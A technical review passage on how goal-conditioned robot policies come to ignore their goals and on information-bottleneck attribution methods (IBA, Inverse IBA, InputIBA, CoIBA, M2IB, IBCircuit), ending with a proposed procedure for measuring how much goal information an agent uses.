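The choice of network also affects whether a policy ignores its goal. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) compared VLAs built on different pretrained vision-language models and trained on the same dataset, in which visual cues matched the instruction. The VLAs varied substantially in how readily they used the cue in place of the instruction. In the early layers, the cue shifted the networks' internal representation of the action towards the wrong task, and only some networks corrected this in later layers. Since ε depends only on the data, it cannot explain these differences.

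### Robots trained without instructions

Training a policy without the instruction is a direct test of how much the dataset requires it. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this in three pilot experiments, using a VLA that combines a pretrained vision-language model with a network that generates movements.

The first used 24 simulated tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark. The policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials, and the policy trained with them in 47.8%. On some tasks the difference was much larger, in both directions. The policy without instructions did better on 10 of the 24 tasks, including putting a bottle in a cabinet, where it succeeded in 70% of trials against 46%. On moving an object from a plate to a bowl, it succeeded in only 26% against 60%. Each task score is based on 50 trials, so some of the differences are probably noise, but the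 34-point gap on the plate-to-bowl task is probably too large to be chance alone.

In the second experiment, Lian and colleagues trained on all four LIBERO suites together. Without instructions, the policy scored 90.2% on Spatial (97.8% with instructions), 99.6% on Object (98.8%) and 86.0% on Long (92.0%). On Goal, where several tasks share one scene, it scored 9.8% without instructions and 97.4% with them. Other VLAs show almost the same drop when an experimenter deletes the instruction after training.

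The third experiment used two large collections of real robot recordings, BridgeDataV2 and Fractal. The final training loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. Lian and colleagues call these comparable, although the first is over 60% higher. The loss is a squared error, so the difference does not give ε in bits. They then tested the policy without instructions in SimplerEnv, a simulation that looks quite different from the recordings. It succeeded in almost no trials, while the ordinary policy averaged 55.2% success.

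The pilots show how well a policy performs without language. Lian and colleagues take them as evidence that standard VLAs often ignore language, but a policy trained with instructions might still use them where they are unnecessary. In the LIBERO experiment, the ordinary policy trained on the same mixture of suites and still followed the instruction on Goal, even though three of the suites hardly needed it. A low average ε therefore does not mean that a policy ignores its goal everywhere. The LIBERO result is a good argument for Lian and colleagues' recommendation to collect more data in ambiguous scenes, where the picture alone does not determine the task.

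LangForce itself is a remedy for datasets that already exist. It adds 64 learned tokens to the vision-language model and passes only their final states to the movement network. Each training example goes through the model twice. In one pass, the tokens come before the instruction and can draw only on the image. In the other, they come after it and can draw on both. The intended training bonus is

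log [π(a|s,g) / p(a|s)] = log p(g|s,a) − log p(g|s)

where p(a|s) is the image-only policy. The average of this quantity is the action-goal information, so the bonus works in the opposite direction to InfoBot's penalty.

Success rose from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa, and from 97.4% to 99.4% on LIBERO's Goal suite. With a real arm picking out one of four vegetables, it rose from 59.2% to 80.8%. The bonus accounts for only part of these gains. On SimplerEnv, success was 57.5% with the extra tokens alone and 61.3% with the two passes but no bonus.

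The gains are also weaker evidence of greater action-goal information than the formula suggests. In practice, LangForce computes the bonus from the tokens of the image-only pass, which depend only on the image and so cannot contain any information about the instruction that the image lacks. Lian and colleagues also report that the model's surprisal at the true instruction, given a Goal image, rose from 8.51 to 9.47 nats per token, which they interpret as preserved uncertainty. But with ten tasks, the real uncertainty about the whole instruction is at most about 2.3 nats. Both figures probably show mainly that the models had become poor at predicting text.

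Xu and colleagues compared LangForce with π0.5 on altered LIBERO tasks. When the instruction named a different object in the Spatial suite, LangForce succeeded in 48% of trials and π0.5 in 1%. When objects in the Goal suite swapped places, LangForce succeeded in 4% and π0.5 in 38%. They suggest that LangForce relies so heavily on language that it neglects visual input. Xu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the gaps are large enough to make this trade-off hard to dismiss.

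Their own method, APT, deliberately starts by training a goal-blind policy. In the first stage, the movement network learns from images and actions alone. The second stage adds the instruction and trains the whole policy. By then, the network has learned most of what it can from the images, so much of the remaining improvement has to come from the instruction. In simulated pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects, adding the first stage raised the success rate from 56% to 84%. The bound on the value of the instruction depends on the data, not the order of training. When ε is low, a policy therefore loses little by ignoring the goal, but training need not produce a policy that does so.

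### Distant goals and present actions

A policy can also lose sensitivity to its goal when there is no instruction and no coloured box that reveals the answer. Many robot recordings come without a stated goal. Hindsight relabelling supplies one by pairing a state and action from a recording with a state reached later in the same recording, which it treats as the goal. If the courier robot turned left and was outside room 12 twenty steps later, the example becomes "to get to room 12 from here, turn left". The horizon is the number of steps between the action and the relabelled goal.

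This is the setting in which Zhou and colleagues proved that action-goal information cannot rise with distance. In symbols, for a later step k′ > k,

I(A_t; S_{t+k′} | S_t) ≤ I(A_t; S_{t+k} | S_t)

This is another case of the data-processing inequality. The present action affects the distant state only through the states in between, so the distant state cannot contain more information about the action than a nearer one does. The result assumes that the recorded behaviour depended only on the current state, which is not quite true of a person carrying a parcel to a room they have in mind.

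The information falls whenever different actions lead to the same later state. An agent may make a mistake and then correct it, or a task may allow several routes to the same result. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an agent that can place three cubes in any of six orders. If all six are equally likely, the state after the first placement shows which cube came first, which is worth log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The finished arrangement is the same for every order, so it gives 0 bits about the first cube.

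A second result limits how far the ideal trained policy can depart from a policy that does not know the goal:

E[ D_TV(π*, β)² ] ≤ E[Δ_Q²]/(8α²) + I(A;G|S)

Here π* is the policy that training aims for, and β is the average behaviour in the recordings at a given state. The total variation distance, D_TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that π* and β give to any set of actions. Δ_Q is the gap between the highest and lowest estimated values of the available actions, and a larger α makes those values influence the policy less. Information is in nats.

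Imitation learning doesn't estimate values, so only the information term applies. If the recorded actions carry 0.01 nats of information about the goals, the root-mean-square distance between the two policies is at most 0.1. Reinforcement learning can also use the value term, but that term also shrinks when the goal is far away, because a single step barely changes the value of eventually reaching it.

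These results explain why a policy might learn little from distant goals, but they do not establish that it will also neglect nearby ones. To test that, Zhou and colleagues used an oracle planner, a program that knows the best route and gives the policy a series of subgoals a fixed number of steps ahead. They varied only the distance of the training goals, keeping the final task and the distance to each subgoal the same. In simulated tasks with a robot arm and several objects, policies trained by imitation became much worse at reaching nearby subgoals as their training goals became more distant. Policies trained by reinforcement learning held up better, though how much better depended on the method.

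Less practice with nearby goals could also explain the result, since a policy that trains on more distant goals sees fewer nearby ones. Performance often stayed good when sampling included distant goals but still favoured nearby ones, which fits either explanation. Zhou and colleagues also replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of the training goals with unrelated states from the dataset, and every method got worse. This replacement directly weakens the link between goals and actions, but it also reduces practice with real goals, so it doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

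They then used their Jacobian measure to calculate how sensitive the policies were to tiny changes in the goal and in the state, and took the goal's share of the total. As training goals became more distant, this share fell for both imitation and reinforcement learning. It fell at every distance tested, including for nearby goals, and the unrelated goals had a similar effect. The policies had become more sensitive to the state and less sensitive to the goal in general.

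The T-maze shows why this measure does not estimate I(A;G|S). Suppose the goal input is the target's horizontal position, and the agent turns left for negative numbers and right for positive ones. A tiny change to a goal of −5 doesn't change the action, so the Jacobian there is zero, even though the action carries one bit about which side the goal is on. The Jacobian also depends on the input's scale. It is useful for comparing similar policies with the same inputs, but it can't be converted into bits.

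Zhou and colleagues also used the Jacobians to improve training. Their method, Sobolev bootstrapping, first trains a teacher policy on nearby goals only. The full policy then learns to match how the teacher's actions respond to small changes in the state. They added this step to an existing method in which the full policy already copied the teacher's actions, so the comparison isolates fairly well the effect of copying the sensitivities. Success rose from 40% to 57% with two cubes, from 4% to 30% with three, and from 26% to 41% on a 4×4 puzzle. Penalising all sensitivity to the state barely helped with three cubes, where success reached at most 5%.

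Although the method copied only sensitivities to the state, the policy also became more sensitive to its goal. When asked to move one cube with two others present as distractions, it succeeded in 74% of trials, up from 18%. Part of this improvement may have come from using the state better, because the method concentrated the policy's sensitivity on the cube it needed to move next instead of leaving it spread across all three. Sensitivity to the state and to the goal changed together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from reading the goal.

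### Goals lost before they reach the policy

Some agents, like InfoBot, pass the goal through an encoder and give the policy only the resulting code, z. This is common in hierarchical agents, where a planner chooses a subgoal and a controller chooses the actions to reach it. If the encoder discards the information the controller needs, the controller's actions can depend on every part of the code and still not depend on the real goal.

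*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent on a number line that can step left or right. Its value function, which estimates how good a position is for reaching the goal, depends only on the distance to the goal. An encoder trained to predict that value can keep the distance and drop the direction. Goals one step to the left and one step to the right then produce the same code, so the controller has no information about which way to step. The same encoder would make the courier robot goal-blind at a fork with two equally distant rooms.

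Hyeon and colleagues measure the controller's error by the average KL divergence between the best action probabilities and its own, and they split this error into two parts:

total error = modelling error + I(A;G|S,Z)

Better training of the controller can reduce the modelling error, but no controller can recover information about the right action that is in the goal but missing from the code. A code is action-sufficient if none of this information is missing.

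A code that predicts value perfectly can still fail this test, because goals with the same value may call for different actions. Hyeon and colleagues calculated the missing action information exactly in a 4×4 grid where an agent moves two coloured cubes. It was 0.0003 for a code that kept only directions, 0.08 for one that kept only distances, and 0.23 for one that kept only the value. The directions code was poor at predicting value, but agents that used it tended to succeed. Across a large collection of codes, success tracked missing action information much more closely than missing value information.

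The same problem appeared in larger simulated tasks with a robot arm. Even when an oracle supplied perfect subgoals, controllers did much worse with an encoder trained to predict value than with one trained together with the controller to predict actions. The value estimates were good, since they rose reliably along the best route. In complete hierarchical agents, switching to the action-trained encoder raised success from 16% to 41% with three cubes, and from 5% to 53% on a cube task with camera images. Giving the controller the uncompressed subgoal loses no information but reached only 23% success with three cubes. The planner has to predict whatever the controller receives, and a full subgoal contains many details that are hard to predict and irrelevant to the action.

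Hyeon and colleagues prove that if an action-trained encoder and controller come within a given margin of the lowest possible loss, the missing information is no larger than that margin. The guarantee covers only the distribution of states and goals used in training. If box colour always revealed the room in training, an encoder that discarded the room number would lose no information by this measure, so it would count as action-sufficient, but the robot would be unable to take a blue box to room 14.

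## How information-bottleneck attribution works

Unlike InfoBot, IBA analyzes a trained network without changing its weights. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) designed it in *Restricting the Flow* to find which parts of a photograph an image classifier needs for its answer. The classifier's answer is a probability for each of many labels, such as "monkey" or "locomotive". The same mathematics works for other kinds of input.

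IBA can be confused with other methods that have similar names. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) describes bottlenecks that become part of an image network during training, and classes IBA separately, as a post-hoc method. The method in *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Image Classification* (Shu, 2025) also changes how a classifier trains, and is not a variant of IBA.

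### Replacing signal with noise

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit outputs a number, called its activation, which later layers use. To apply IBA, a tester picks one layer, whose activations are R. The tester first runs the network on many ordinary inputs and records each unit's mean activation, μ, and standard deviation, σ. Then, for the one input under study, the tester replaces every activation with a mixture:

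Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

Here ε is random noise from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each unit has its own λ between 0 and 1. The later layers receive the unit's original activation if λ is 1, and if λ is 0 they receive a random number that would be typical for that unit but doesn't depend on the input.

Suppose a unit has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and its activation for this photograph is 2.5. At λ = 0.5, the later layers receive a random number with mean 2.25 and standard deviation 0.25. This number is enough to infer that the activation was probably above average, but not exactly how far above.

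The noise has the unit's own mean and variance so that later layers receive values roughly like those they received in training. Setting activations to zero instead might disrupt the network just because zero is an unusual value for that unit, whether or not the information mattered. But the match is exact only when λ is 0 or 1. With a half-and-half mixture, the variance of Z across inputs is half the usual value, since 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Schulz and colleagues also point out that λ depends on the input, which can shift the mean and variance further.

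### The cost of one unit

IBA measures how much signal gets through a unit by comparing two distributions of Z. P(Z|R) is the distribution the later layers receive, given the actual activation. Q(Z) is the pure-noise distribution they would receive if λ were 0. The KL divergence between them is the unit's penalty.

Both distributions are normal, so the divergence has an exact formula. For a first distribution with mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁, and a second with mean m₂ and standard deviation s₂, it is

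D = ln(s₂/s₁) + [s₁² + (m₁ − m₂)²]/(2s₂²) − ½

In this case m₁ = λR + (1 − λ)μ and s₁ = (1 − λ)σ, while m₂ = μ and s₂ = σ. It helps to standardise the activation by writing r = (R − μ)/σ, the number of standard deviations by which the activation differs from its mean. The difference between the means is then λσr, σ cancels, and the formula becomes

cost = −ln(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²r² − 1] nats

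The unit in the example has r = 1. At λ = 0.5, its cost is 0.693 + ½(0.25 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.443 nats, or about 0.64 bits. At λ = 0.9, it is 2.303 + ½(0.01 + 0.81 − 1) = 2.213 nats, or about 3.19 bits. The following costs, in bits, come from the same formula:

| Share of signal, λ | Average activation (r = 0) | One standard deviation away (r = 1) | Three standard deviations away (r = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
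| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 2.08 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 3.19 | 7.87 |

Unusual activations add more information than average ones because the measure is based on surprise. An average activation still adds some, because less noise makes it clearer that the activation is average. The first tenth of the signal adds almost none, which matters when a large region has a low score.

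As λ approaches 1, the information term grows without limit, since passing on a real number exactly would take infinitely many digits. IBA can therefore measure how much information gets through at a chosen noise level, but not the total in an untouched layer.

### Why the total is an upper bound

IBA adds up the costs of all the units. The total is at least as large as the mutual information between R and Z, and usually larger, for the same reason that InfoBot's KL term exceeded the information it limited:

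I(R;Z) = E[ D(P(Z|R) ‖ Q(Z)) ] − D(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z))

P(Z) is the true distribution of Z over all inputs. It can't be computed for a large network, because that would require integrating over everything the layer might output. IBA uses Q(Z) in its place and drops the last term. That term is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so dropping it can only make the estimate too high. Schulz and colleagues consider a normal distribution reasonable for a single unit, since activations straight after many kinds of layer are roughly normal. They also assume that the units are independent, which they accept will generally be false.

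For one unit with normally distributed activations, the estimate is only slightly higher than the true mutual information. At λ = 0.5, the true value is exactly 0.5 bits and the average estimate is 0.64 bits. At λ = 0.9, they are 3.18 and 3.19 bits.

The excess can be large when units duplicate each other. Suppose 100 units always have the same activation, and each has λ = 0.5 and independent noise. IBA's total is 64 bits, but the later layers receive 100 noisy readings of one number, which together contain about 3.3 bits about it. Units in real networks often overlap in what they respond to, so a large total is weak evidence that much distinct information got through.

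### Choosing where the noise goes

So far, λ could have any value. IBA chooses the values by minimising a loss with two parts:

L = L_CE + βL_I

L_CE is the cross-entropy, −ln p(y|Z), which rises as the network assigns the label y a lower probability given the noisy activations Z. L_I is the total information, in nats, counted across all the units, and β is the weight given to it. If β is 0.1, keeping a region that carries 5 nats is worthwhile only if losing it would raise the cross-entropy by more than 0.5, which is the rise when the label's probability falls from 100% to about 61%.

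The per-sample version of IBA solves this problem separately for each input. It starts with λ at about 0.993 everywhere, so that almost all of the signal gets through, and then adjusts every λ by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed. Schulz and colleagues used ten steps and ran ten copies of the photograph with different noise at each step, so one result took 100 runs of the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists the need to run a new optimisation for every attribution as a drawback of the approach.

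To draw a map, the program adds up the information passed at each position in the layer and scales the result to the size of the photograph. The method also blurs the λ values slightly during optimisation, because some layers skip part of their input and, without blurring, the solution settled into a grid of kept and discarded points.

In the readout version, a second, small network predicts the λ values. It takes activations from several depths of the classifier and learns from the whole training set to minimise the same loss. Once trained, it produces a map without further optimisation. The team generally recommend the per-sample version, which did better in their tests and needs only the units' means and variances.

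The information term in the loss is a sum over every unit, so it is usually several orders of magnitude larger than the cross-entropy. Schulz and colleagues therefore set β in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of units in the layer. They preferred 10/k, at which an average of 0.1 nats per unit adds 1 to the loss. With this setting on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, optimisation reduced the information term to about 4% of its initial value, and the network classified 98.4% of images correctly. At 100/k, it classified 42.7% correctly because the noise had begun to destroy evidence it needed. At 1000/k or above, no information remained and the map was uniform.

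Accuracy was 98.4% with the optimised noise but only 76.0% for ResNet-50 without any noise, because the optimisation uses the correct label and can mask evidence for other labels. For roughly a fifth of the images, the resulting map therefore explains an answer that the unmodified network would not have given. This does little harm if you want to see what a classifier could use to recognise a monkey, but it is a serious problem if you want to know why the network answered as it did. In that case, the optimisation should target the network's own output.

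### What a score of zero guarantees

IBA provides a narrow guarantee. If a part of the layer scores zero and the network still produces the output, the network does not need information from that part to produce it. A zero score means that noise has completely replaced the signal there. Although the score can overestimate the information, it is an upper bound, so when it is zero, the true amount is too. The guarantee also covers all the zero-scored parts together, because noise replaces them at the same time.

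The network might still use those parts when there is no noise, as Schulz and colleagues state. A photograph of two monkeys contains more evidence than the label "monkey" requires, so the bottleneck may discard one monkey to pass less information. Similarly, if the courier robot has a blue box and the number 12, either could be enough to send it to room 12. The bottleneck might keep only the box, and the number would then score zero even if the robot would follow it whenever the box was plain.

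The guarantee also applies only to one input, one layer and one output, and only if the network still produces that output with the bottleneck in place. At a β of 1000/k, every part of the image scores zero, but these scores are meaningless because the network no longer recognises anything.

In practice, scores are close to zero but rarely exactly zero, because the function that produces λ never quite reaches 0. This small remainder can matter in a large region. Suppose 10,000 units all respond to the same thing, with λ = 0.1. Each unit adds only 0.02 bits to the total, but later layers could average away most of the noise and recover about 3.5 bits. The region's total of about 220 bits would show that it still carries information, but no single unit's score would. A tester can check whether this information matters by setting λ to exactly 0 throughout the region and running the network again.

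A high score does not guarantee that the network needs the information, because the total may count the same information many times and ten steps of optimisation may leave in some signal that the network could do without. Schulz and colleagues mention that maps can vary slightly from run to run because the noise is random.

### The original tests

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a real network, so researchers have to test attribution methods indirectly. Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten other methods on ResNet-50 and an older classifier, VGG-16, using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

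The degradation test divides a photograph into square tiles and ranks them by attribution score. It then replaces the tiles with a constant colour one at a time and records the probability of the correct label. It runs once with the highest-ranked tiles first, which should ruin the classification quickly, and once with the lowest-ranked first, which should barely affect it. The test score is the area between the two probability curves.

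The bounding-box test used 11,849 photographs in which a hand-drawn box around the object covered less than a third of the picture. For a box containing n pixels, the test measured what share of the n highest-scored pixels fell inside it.

| Method | Degradation, ResNet-50 | Degradation, VGG-16 | Bounding box, ResNet-50 | Bounding box, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA, per-sample (β = 10/k) | 0.572 | 0.582 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
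| IBA, readout | 0.536 | 0.490 | 0.484 | 0.437 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.555 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.510 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.420 | 0.372 | 0.396 |
| Occlusion (14×14 patches) | 0.228 | 0.402 | 0.341 | 0.358 |
| Random scores | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

(The degradation figures are for tiles of 8×8 pixels. Occlusion blanks out one patch at a time and measures the drop in accuracy. The two Grad-CAM methods and integrated gradients use gradients, which measure how strongly a tiny change in one number would affect the output.)

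IBA's lead in the degradation test is small. With larger tiles on ResNet-50, Guided Grad-CAM scored 0.577 and IBA's best setting scored 0.573. The comparison also favoured IBA, because the team tuned IBA's settings on this same test but ran the rival methods with the settings their inventors suggested.

The bounding-box result is more impressive. IBA beat the best competing method by 0.152 on both networks, and the team had not tuned it for this test. But a box marks where a person sees the object, and a network might recognise a locomotive by its tracks, in which case an accurate map would score poorly. IBA therefore probably finds objects well, but the result is somewhat less direct evidence that it finds what the network relies on.

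A third test covered random sets of pixels and checked whether the drop in the label's score matched the total attribution of those pixels. Per-sample IBA did best on both networks once the test covered more than about 2% of the picture.

The last check was whether the map depends on what the network has learned. Some attribution methods produce clear outlines of objects even when the network's weights are random, so their maps can't be explaining what it learned. Starting from the final layer, the team replaced the trained weights with random ones and measured how similar the new maps were to the old, on a scale where identical maps score 1. Randomising the final layer alone lowered the similarity for IBA by about 0.4. Maps from integrated gradients changed somewhat more. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation gave similar maps even after much of the network had become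 random. IBA passes this check, and any method should pass it before being used to judge what training has produced.

### Finding all the evidence

Even with this guarantee, a discarded part might have been enough by itself. Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features* because a doctor reading a chest X-ray wants to see every sign of disease, not just enough to justify the diagnosis.

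Their Inverse IBA turns the problem round. Ordinary IBA looks for the least information that preserves the output. The inverse version looks for the smallest part whose removal destroys it. It swaps signal and noise in the mixture that the network receives and rewards a high cross-entropy instead of a low one:

Z_inv = λε + (1 − λ)R

L_inv = βL_I − L_CE(Z_inv)

A λ near 1 now means that the region must be removed to eliminate the network's evidence. If two regions are each sufficient, removing one leaves the output intact, so the optimisation has to give both a λ near 1.

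In one X-ray, ordinary IBA highlighted two areas with the highest severity score, while the inverse version highlighted every area with that score and one milder area. On a COVID-19 dataset, the inverse maps overlapped better with the affected regions for all three detectors, each for a different severity. On a second dataset covering eight conditions, they overlapped less well than the ordinary maps (0.088 against 0.114). A map that shows all the evidence does not always look right to a doctor, but the inverse version is the better choice when an area that scores zero might contain backup evidence.

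### Which layer to test

The tester's choice of layer changes the result. Early layers of an image network preserve fine detail that could make the map sharper, while later layers have combined that detail into larger, blurrier regions. However, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) found in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* that IBA overestimates the information passing through the bottleneck more severely at layers closer to the input. The penalty on information is then too high, so the optimisation adds noise to features the network needs. As they moved the bottleneck towards the first layer, a broom in one photograph gradually vanished from the map.

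To fix this, InputIBA first runs ordinary IBA on a deep layer, where the approximation is better. It then trains a generator to find an input mask that produces the same pattern in that layer, and uses the mask to better estimate the distribution of Z. Its penalty formula includes the generator's mask as an extra term, and reduces to the unit penalty given earlier when that mask is zero. On a measure of how tightly the map fits the object's box, InputIBA scored 0.476 and IBA scored 0.356. One image took 24 seconds on a graphics processor.

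Zhang and colleagues also tried ordinary IBA on an LSTM trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary. IBA gave almost every word a high score. The summary after the fifth word reflects all of the first five words, so information at that position may have come from an earlier word. IBA measures information where the tester adds the noise, and linking that place to a part of the input takes a separate argument.

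The same caution applies to transformers, the networks behind language models and most VLAs. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or patches of an image, and mixes information between them at each layer. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) were the first to apply IBA to a transformer, in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*. They used BERT, a twelve-layer language model, and placed the bottleneck after the ninth layer. The formulas are the same as for images, and the information terms at each token's position are added up to give one score per token.

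To check the scores, they deleted the 11% of tokens that ranked highest and measured how far the correct answer's probability fell. On film reviews it fell by 0.229 with IBA, compared with 0.090 for integrated gradients and 0.038 for LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. IBA also produced the largest drop on three tests of whether one sentence follows from another. On news articles it came third, with a drop of 0.029 against 0.036 and 0.033 for the other two methods, but all three drops were so small that the ranking means little. The results also varied by layer, with layers 1, 8 and 9 giving the most useful scores on film reviews. They suspect that the first layer still represents the words separately, while the later two contain most of the information needed for the answer.

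In *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) systematically tested this dependence in image transformers. The further apart two layers were, the more their IBA maps of the same decision differed. In one example, the second layer's map highlighted a barrel, the fifth layer's highlighted the top of some wheels, and the eighth layer's highlighted the bottom of the wheels. They also recorded which layer gave the best map for each image. Each layer was best for a roughly equal share of the images, so no single layer was a good default.

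CoIBA adds noise to a series of layers at once and uses one λ per token for all of them. A token can then have a low score only if the network can do without it in every one of those layers. CoIBA did better than IBA at the sixth layer on all ten networks in the main test, both when the most important pixels were removed first and when they were added first. On one widely used network, the removal score improved from 17.23 to 13.01 (lower is better) and the insertion score from 59.06 to 62.58.

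CoIBA makes the map more dependable, but not necessarily the number of bits. Its loss includes the information term for only the first layer in the series, which it uses as an upper bound for the average over the others. A reading in bits is specific to its place in a particular network, so "3 bits" at the fourth layer of one network shouldn't be compared with "3 bits" at the ninth layer of another, even though Schulz and colleagues presented comparison between models as an advantage of having a unit.

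### Which output to preserve

The loss function has to define what counts as keeping the output. For a classifier, the cross-entropy of a label defines this. For networks that output a number, Khakzar and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy with a squared error. They tried several targets, including a known correct score and the network's own score without noise. The second target avoids the problem with the 98.4%, because the loss then penalises any departure from the network's own score, whether or not that score is correct.

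Networks that compare pictures with captions have no label. CLIP, the best-known example, turns the picture and the caption into separate lists of numbers, which are similar when the caption fits. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) introduced M2IB, a version of information-bottleneck attribution for such networks. M2IB restricts the information from either the picture or the caption while preserving the match between them.

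This exposed another weakness in IBA, which searches for evidence in favour of whatever target it is given, even a wrong one. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, show that M2IB produces confident maps even for an unrelated picture and caption. They attribute this to the loss, which requires an equally good fit from every pair. TIB adds a small network that estimates how unreliable a pair is, and relaxes the requirement when the estimate is high.

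The test of TIB used pictures with a known correct region and captions that were accurate, incomplete or partly false. With accurate captions, the overlap between the attribution map and the correct region averaged 16.3% for TIB and 14.2% for M2IB. With partly false captions, it averaged 11.8% for TIB and 8.7% for M2IB. TIB's overlap is consistently higher, but both methods' overlaps are low, so neither shows precisely what CLIP uses.

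In *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) object that IBA's optimisation can settle on different solutions in different runs, and that the result depends heavily on β. They add that because a KL divergence is never negative, a map cannot distinguish evidence for the output from evidence against it. In their example, M2IB highlighted a cat's face when the caption was about a dog.

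Their alternative, NIB, uses a single λ for all units and shrinks the noise to zero, so it gives the same result every time. They report average improvements over earlier methods of 9% for images and 58.83% for text. Huang and colleagues later found M2IB more accurate than NIB at locating the correct region, at 14.2% against 12.0%, so the advantage depends on the test. NIB is also unsuitable for measuring bits, because the information in its formula is inversely proportional to the variance of the noise and becomes infinite as the noise disappears. Its scores can still rank features, but they have no meaningful unit.

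*IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same noise for a different purpose, to find which components of GPT-2, a small language model, carry out a given task. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The method assigns a λ to each attention head, the component that moves information between tokens, or to each connection between components, rather than to each number in a layer. It also fits one set of λ values to many sentences together, so the result describes the task rather than a single input.

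In place of the cross-entropy, their loss uses the KL divergence between the model's original output and its output with noise:

L = D(p_original ‖ p_noisy) + βL_I

The noisy model now has to reproduce the original model's whole output distribution, including its uncertainty and mistakes, so nobody has to supply a correct answer. After the optimisation, the method keeps the components with the highest λ. On this task and one about dates, it produced smaller sets of components that reproduced the model's behaviour more faithfully than those from rival methods. Those methods swap in activations from an altered sentence, which a person has to design for each task. A policy also outputs a distribution, over actions instead of words, so the same loss can preserve an agent's behaviour without anyone specifying the correct action.

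## Applying the bottleneck to an agent's goal input

No published study appears to have applied IBA to the policy of a reinforcement-learning agent or a robot, let alone to its goal input, so the test below combines parts that researchers have tried separately. The closest published method trains a mask that hides part of what a trained agent sees, then checks whether the agent still acts the same way.

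### Masks for trained agents

In *Self-Supervised Discovering of Causal Features*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2020) trained such masks for agents that play Atari games or drive a simulated car. They first trained each agent normally and froze it. A second network, SSINet, then gave each pixel a weight between 0 and 1, and the frozen agent received the image multiplied by these weights. SSINet's loss was the squared difference between the agent's actions on the masked and original images, plus a penalty on the total weight. As the team raised the penalty in the driving task, the mask shrank to the inner edges of the lane markings and lost distant markings before nearby ones.

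*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) introduced VisionMask, a later method of this kind that draws a separate map for each action the agent could take. The pixels selected for the chosen action should lead the frozen agent to that action, and those selected for other actions should lead it away. The unselected pixels should leave the agent with no preference, and the map should stay small. In six game and driving environments, the agent chose the same action from the masked picture as from the full one in 87.8% to 99.6% of test states, more often than with any of the five rival methods. In one Super Mario scene, the map highlighted a piranha plant, and deleting the plant changed the agent's action from moving left to jumping right.

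Both methods take the agent's own action as the target, and a test of goal reading should do the same. But their masks don't measure how much information they remove. Multiplying a pixel by 0.5 removes none, because a later layer could in principle double the value. Only adding noise or replacing the value completely gives a count in bits. Both methods also cover only images. Zuo and colleagues leave other kinds of input, and the agent's long-term goals, to future work.

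Yu, Lei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Action Residuals* that a noisy bottleneck can also be fitted to a robot policy after training, with the policy's weights frozen. Their bottleneck compresses the robot's observations into a short noisy code. To steer the policy, a second learner adjusts this code to get more reward, which raised success on four real tasks by an average of 33.7 percentage points. Because the bottleneck covers everything the policy observes, its KL term cannot separate information about the goal from information about the scene.

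### The procedure

1. Choose a list of goals and a set of states, including decision states. Pair every goal with every state.
2. For each pair, record the agent's action distribution without noise, π(a|s,g).
3. Measure the mean and standard deviation of the goal input over the list of goals. If the network first converts the goal into a longer list of numbers, called an embedding, measure them there instead.
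4. Replace the goal input or embedding with IBA's mixture of signal and noise, at a point before the network combines it with the state. Leave the state and all the weights as they are.
5. Run the network with many draws of noise and average the action probabilities. Call the result the noised policy, π_λ(a|s,g).
6. Find the λ that minimises, on average over the goals, D(π(a|s,g) ‖ π_λ(a|s,g)) + β × (bits passed).
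7. Repeat this for a wide range of β, and plot the change in action, which is the first term, against the bits passed. Also measure the change in action with λ set to exactly 0.
8. Do the same in every state, and report the states separately.

Where the noise is added matters most. Suppose the courier robot's network combines the room number with the camera picture in its third layer. Noise in the fourth layer would also destroy information about walls and doors, so even a robot that ignores its goal would change its actions. M2IB, the method for networks that match pictures with captions, is a precedent for adding noise to only one input, because it puts separate bottlenecks into CLIP's text encoder and image encoder. Noise added too late can also miss some of the goal information. In π0.5 the instruction reaches the action by two routes, and a bottleneck on one would not block the other.

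Leaving the state intact means the count measures only information from the goal, as in the variational bandwidth bottleneck (VBB) of Goyal and colleagues. Pairing every goal with every state, including a blue box with the number 14, makes goal and state independent, which Goyal and colleagues had to assume when deriving the VBB.

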